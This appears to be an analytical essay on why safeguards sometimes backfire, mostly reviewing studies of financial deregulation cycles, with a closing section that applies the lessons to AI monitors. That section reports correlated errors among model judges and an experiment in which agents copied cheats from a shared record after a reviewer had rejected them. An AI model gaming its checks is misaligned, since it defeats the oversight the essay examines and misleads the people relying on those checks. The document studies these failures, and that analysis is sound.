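The older cases are in the table because something went wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Suppose a protective device acts 1,000 times, preventing a loss of 1 on 990 occasions and adding a loss of 50 on the other ten. It has prevented losses of 990 and caused losses of 500, so its owner should keep it. If each failure had added a loss of 100 instead, the device would have done slightly more harm than good. But investigators would write reports only on the ten failures, because few people study an ordinary shutdown, and readers of those reports could not tell whether the device did more good than harm.

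Some records include successes as well as failures. Jets with the newest flight protections have far fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation, and European floods now kill a smaller share of the people exposed to them. Other improvements contributed to both trends, but neither trend seems consistent with safeguards that usually backfire.

Finance offers another test. If bank rules mostly caused trouble, crises should become less common when governments loosen them.

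### Loosening before financial crises

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an IMF working paper, examines ten famous booms and busts, from England's South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish crisis that began in 2008. Governments usually loosened the rules or enforced them less during the boom, then tightened them after the crash. The South Sea Bubble, for example, led to a law against forming joint-stock companies without Parliament's approval. Parliament repealed that law in 1825, at the height of the next bubble. Sweden's crisis in the 1990s fits the pattern least, because Sweden freed its banks to lend but did not let supervision weaken.

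Dagher chose these episodes because they ended in crashes, so his study has the same selection problem as the table. It can't show how often governments loosened rules without a crisis. He also warns that supervision is hard to measure. For example, Ireland's central bank spent more on staff throughout the country's boom, while the government openly favoured "light-touch" regulation.

*Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, a speech Barr (2025) gave as a Federal Reserve governor, describes a similar pattern before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the crisis of 2008. Savings and loans were American lenders that specialised in mortgages. When high interest rates weakened them, Congress and their regulator lowered their capital requirements and let them make riskier loans, hoping they would outgrow their problems. Many insolvent lenders stayed open and lost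 more money, which made the crisis larger than it would have been if regulators had closed them early. The clean-up cost $160 billion, about 5 per cent of a year's GDP.

Barr's definition of weakening includes rules that stay the same while finance changes. Finance changes in nearly every boom, so this definition makes the pattern easier to find. The savings and loan case is stronger evidence than the 1920s, when the problem was mostly a failure to update old rules.

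A better test would start with changes in regulation and see what followed, whether or not there was a crisis. *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes* (Grimm, Schularick and Verner, 2026) does this for 18 rich countries since the Second World War, using a record of 386 changes in banking policy. After reforms that directly let banks lend more, such as removing a ceiling on credit, GDP rose for two to four years but returned to its trend after about eight. By then the cumulative risk of a financial crisis was 10 percentage points higher than without the reform.

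Grimm and colleagues found no such pattern for other banking reforms, among which they include changes to capital requirements. They also recorded only whether a rule existed, not how strict it was. Their results therefore support caution about removing limits on lending but provide little evidence about the effects of slightly lowering a capital ratio. They estimate that the extra growth would be worth the extra risk to people whose risk aversion is at most moderately high, so a reform that makes crises more likely isn't necessarily a mistake.

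Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021), in *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, found that crises in 138 countries between 1996 and 2017 were most likely at middling levels of regulation. On that pattern, a lightly regulated country may add to its risk by tightening its rules a little, as a strictly regulated one does by loosening them a little.

Arnold Kling, a former Fed economist, argues in *Not What They Had in Mind* (2009) that the remedies for earlier crises helped cause the one in 2008. For example, regulators had encouraged banks to use credit ratings to meet their capital requirements, and rating agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later lost much of their value. Kling considers capital rules the most important cause of the crisis, but this ranking depends on weights he chose himself.

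Some of Barr's examples support Kling. Limits on opening branches prevented American banks from spreading their risks in the 1920s, and caps on deposit rates later made it hard for savings and loans to compete for savers' money. Both rules were restrictive and harmful. But a capital rule that requires little capital against a risky security because it has a high rating is too lax about the risk. Kling's argument is therefore more convincing against badly designed rules than against strict ones.

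### Why regulators follow the cycle

In *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, McDonnell (2013) gives two main explanations for why regulators loosen rules in booms. First, voters and regulators give too much weight to recent and vivid events, so they worry about crises just after one and forget them in good times. Second, banks always have a strong interest in the rules, while the public notices them only after a crash. McDonnell concludes that American rules have, on average, been about as strict as they should be, but tighten and loosen at the wrong times.

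Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, instead describes a ratchet: after each crisis, Congress adds new laws to the old ones, and the system becomes more complex and opaque. This fits the growth of the rulebook better than the strictness of the rules. Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, calculates that recent American changes and proposals would lower the capital required of the eight largest banks by 6 per cent, or about $60 billion, during a stock market boom. A ratchet alone would not produce cuts of this kind, though Barr is a party to the dispute, having voted against the changes that apply to large banks.

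Politicians may also loosen rules to impress voters. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to show their competence. Dagher points out that a simpler model would also produce a cycle. If voters and honest politicians all wrongly believe that a crisis has become less likely, they will see less reason to protect against one, and limits on lobbying would not correct their mistake.

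*Financial Regulatory Actions over the Cycle* provides direct evidence about enforcement. It covers 9,750 actions against American investment advisers between 1990 and 2019, and finds that regulators took fewer actions after booms and more after busts. To test whether the business cycle caused this change, the study used military contracts, which can lift a state's economy for reasons unrelated to its financial firms. The pattern may not mean that regulators became more lenient in booms, because falling prices tend to expose frauds that rising prices had hidden.

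Albers, Nützenadel and Scheib (2026), in *Has the Regulatory Cycle Weakened?*, studied a century of banking law in 14 countries. Deregulation was associated with more risk-taking and more credit, but the regulatory cycle has weakened over time. They attribute the weakening to money moving more freely between countries, which makes national rules less effective.

Regulators seem to loosen rules in booms often enough to pose a serious risk, though not every time. Fading memory and lobbying would both lead to loose rules late in a boom, so it is hard to say which matters more. Barr gave a recent example in a discussion after his 2025 speech, saying that lighter supervision of regional banks had contributed to the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two others in 2023 (Brookings, 2025). He was the Fed's vice chair for supervision when the banks failed, which gave him a reason to emphasise decisions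 made before he arrived.

### Repairs that conflict

Romano suggests that laws passed after a crisis should expire unless Congress renews them. This would remove hasty rules, but it could also remove good ones at the worst time. If Congress passed a law two years after a crash and it expired ten years later, the renewal vote might come in the middle of the next boom.

Automatic triggers, one of the remedies McDonnell considers, would make it harder for politicians to loosen rules in good times, but abrupt thresholds contributed to the trouble at Wivenhoe and in China. European regulators have compromised on the countercyclical buffer. Döme and Sigmund (2025) found that these regulators do not strictly follow the international rules and often keep the buffer above zero in normal times. They also estimate that banks would have had enough capital to avoid government help in 2007–08 had this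 approach been in place. This estimate assumes that regulators would have resisted pressure to lower the buffer during the boom and that banks would not have taken more risk in response.

Simple rules are easier to check but may also be easier to avoid. *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation* (Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira, 2026) compared changes to bank rules in 21 countries. New rules that were both strict and complex reduced a measure of risk to the whole financial system by about a fifth over two years. The effect of strict but simple rules faded within a year, probably because banks found ways around them. Complex rules that were not strict were associated with weaker bank shares. A language model ranked the rules by strictness and complexity, so its mistakes could have affected these results.

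Complexity also has drawbacks that the study could miss, as Perrow's theory of accidents suggests. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* (Awrey and Judge, 2020) reports that the British rulebook for banks grew from about 400,000 words in 2007 to more than 720,000 in 2017. Awrey and Judge argue that regulators can never fully know how a changing financial system will respond to a new rule, so they should review rules more often after adopting them.

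Common standards can conflict with diversity. After 2008, regulators required banks to send standard derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, through clearing houses. Suppose bank A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10. If they settle separately, the failure of one bank can leave another unpaid. A clearing house that stands between all three can cancel the debts, but its failure would hurt all three. Awrey and Judge report that the rule made the market more transparent, but also created new risks to the whole system and gave banks less reason to monitor one another.

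Fast action and staged release are easier to reconcile, because a safeguard can make changes slowly and reverse them quickly. The countercyclical buffer and Cloudflare's new release system both work this way. This doesn't help when the urgent step is itself a new change, such as blocking an attack. The quick reversal also needs testing, as Cloudflare learned from its kill switch in December 2025.

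### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

The best evidence concerns many AI monitors failing at once. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, and in one experiment nine model judges were worth only about two independent votes. Nobody has yet shown that these shared mistakes made a real accident worse. For that to happen, a company would also have to rely on the monitors' agreement or cut back human review because of it. The histories of levees and the early Fed give some reason to expect such reliance, but how much companies reduce other checks when they add AI monitors is not yet known.

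In Vaid's experiments with cheating agents, agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected them, so keeping rejected work where other agents could read it helped spread the cheating. This is some evidence for a mechanism that is less visible in the older cases. How far the cheating spread depended on the model.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written policies already leave room for loosening under pressure from rivals, but the harm from doing so is still a prediction. The comparison with banking is also incomplete, since bankers and regulators loosen rules partly because they forget the last crisis, and AI developers have not had a crisis on that scale. Competition alone could lead to looser rules, but the banking studies don't test that.

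The idea that withdrawing one model could overload the others rests mainly on an analogy with power plants and servers. Developers could test it by measuring how much spare capacity they have and how quickly customers can switch. A safeguard that reverses its effect in rare conditions, as Chernobyl's control rods did, is harder to detect. Testing a monitor on ordinary work would not reveal this, so developers would have to test what its interventions do when an AI system is already failing.
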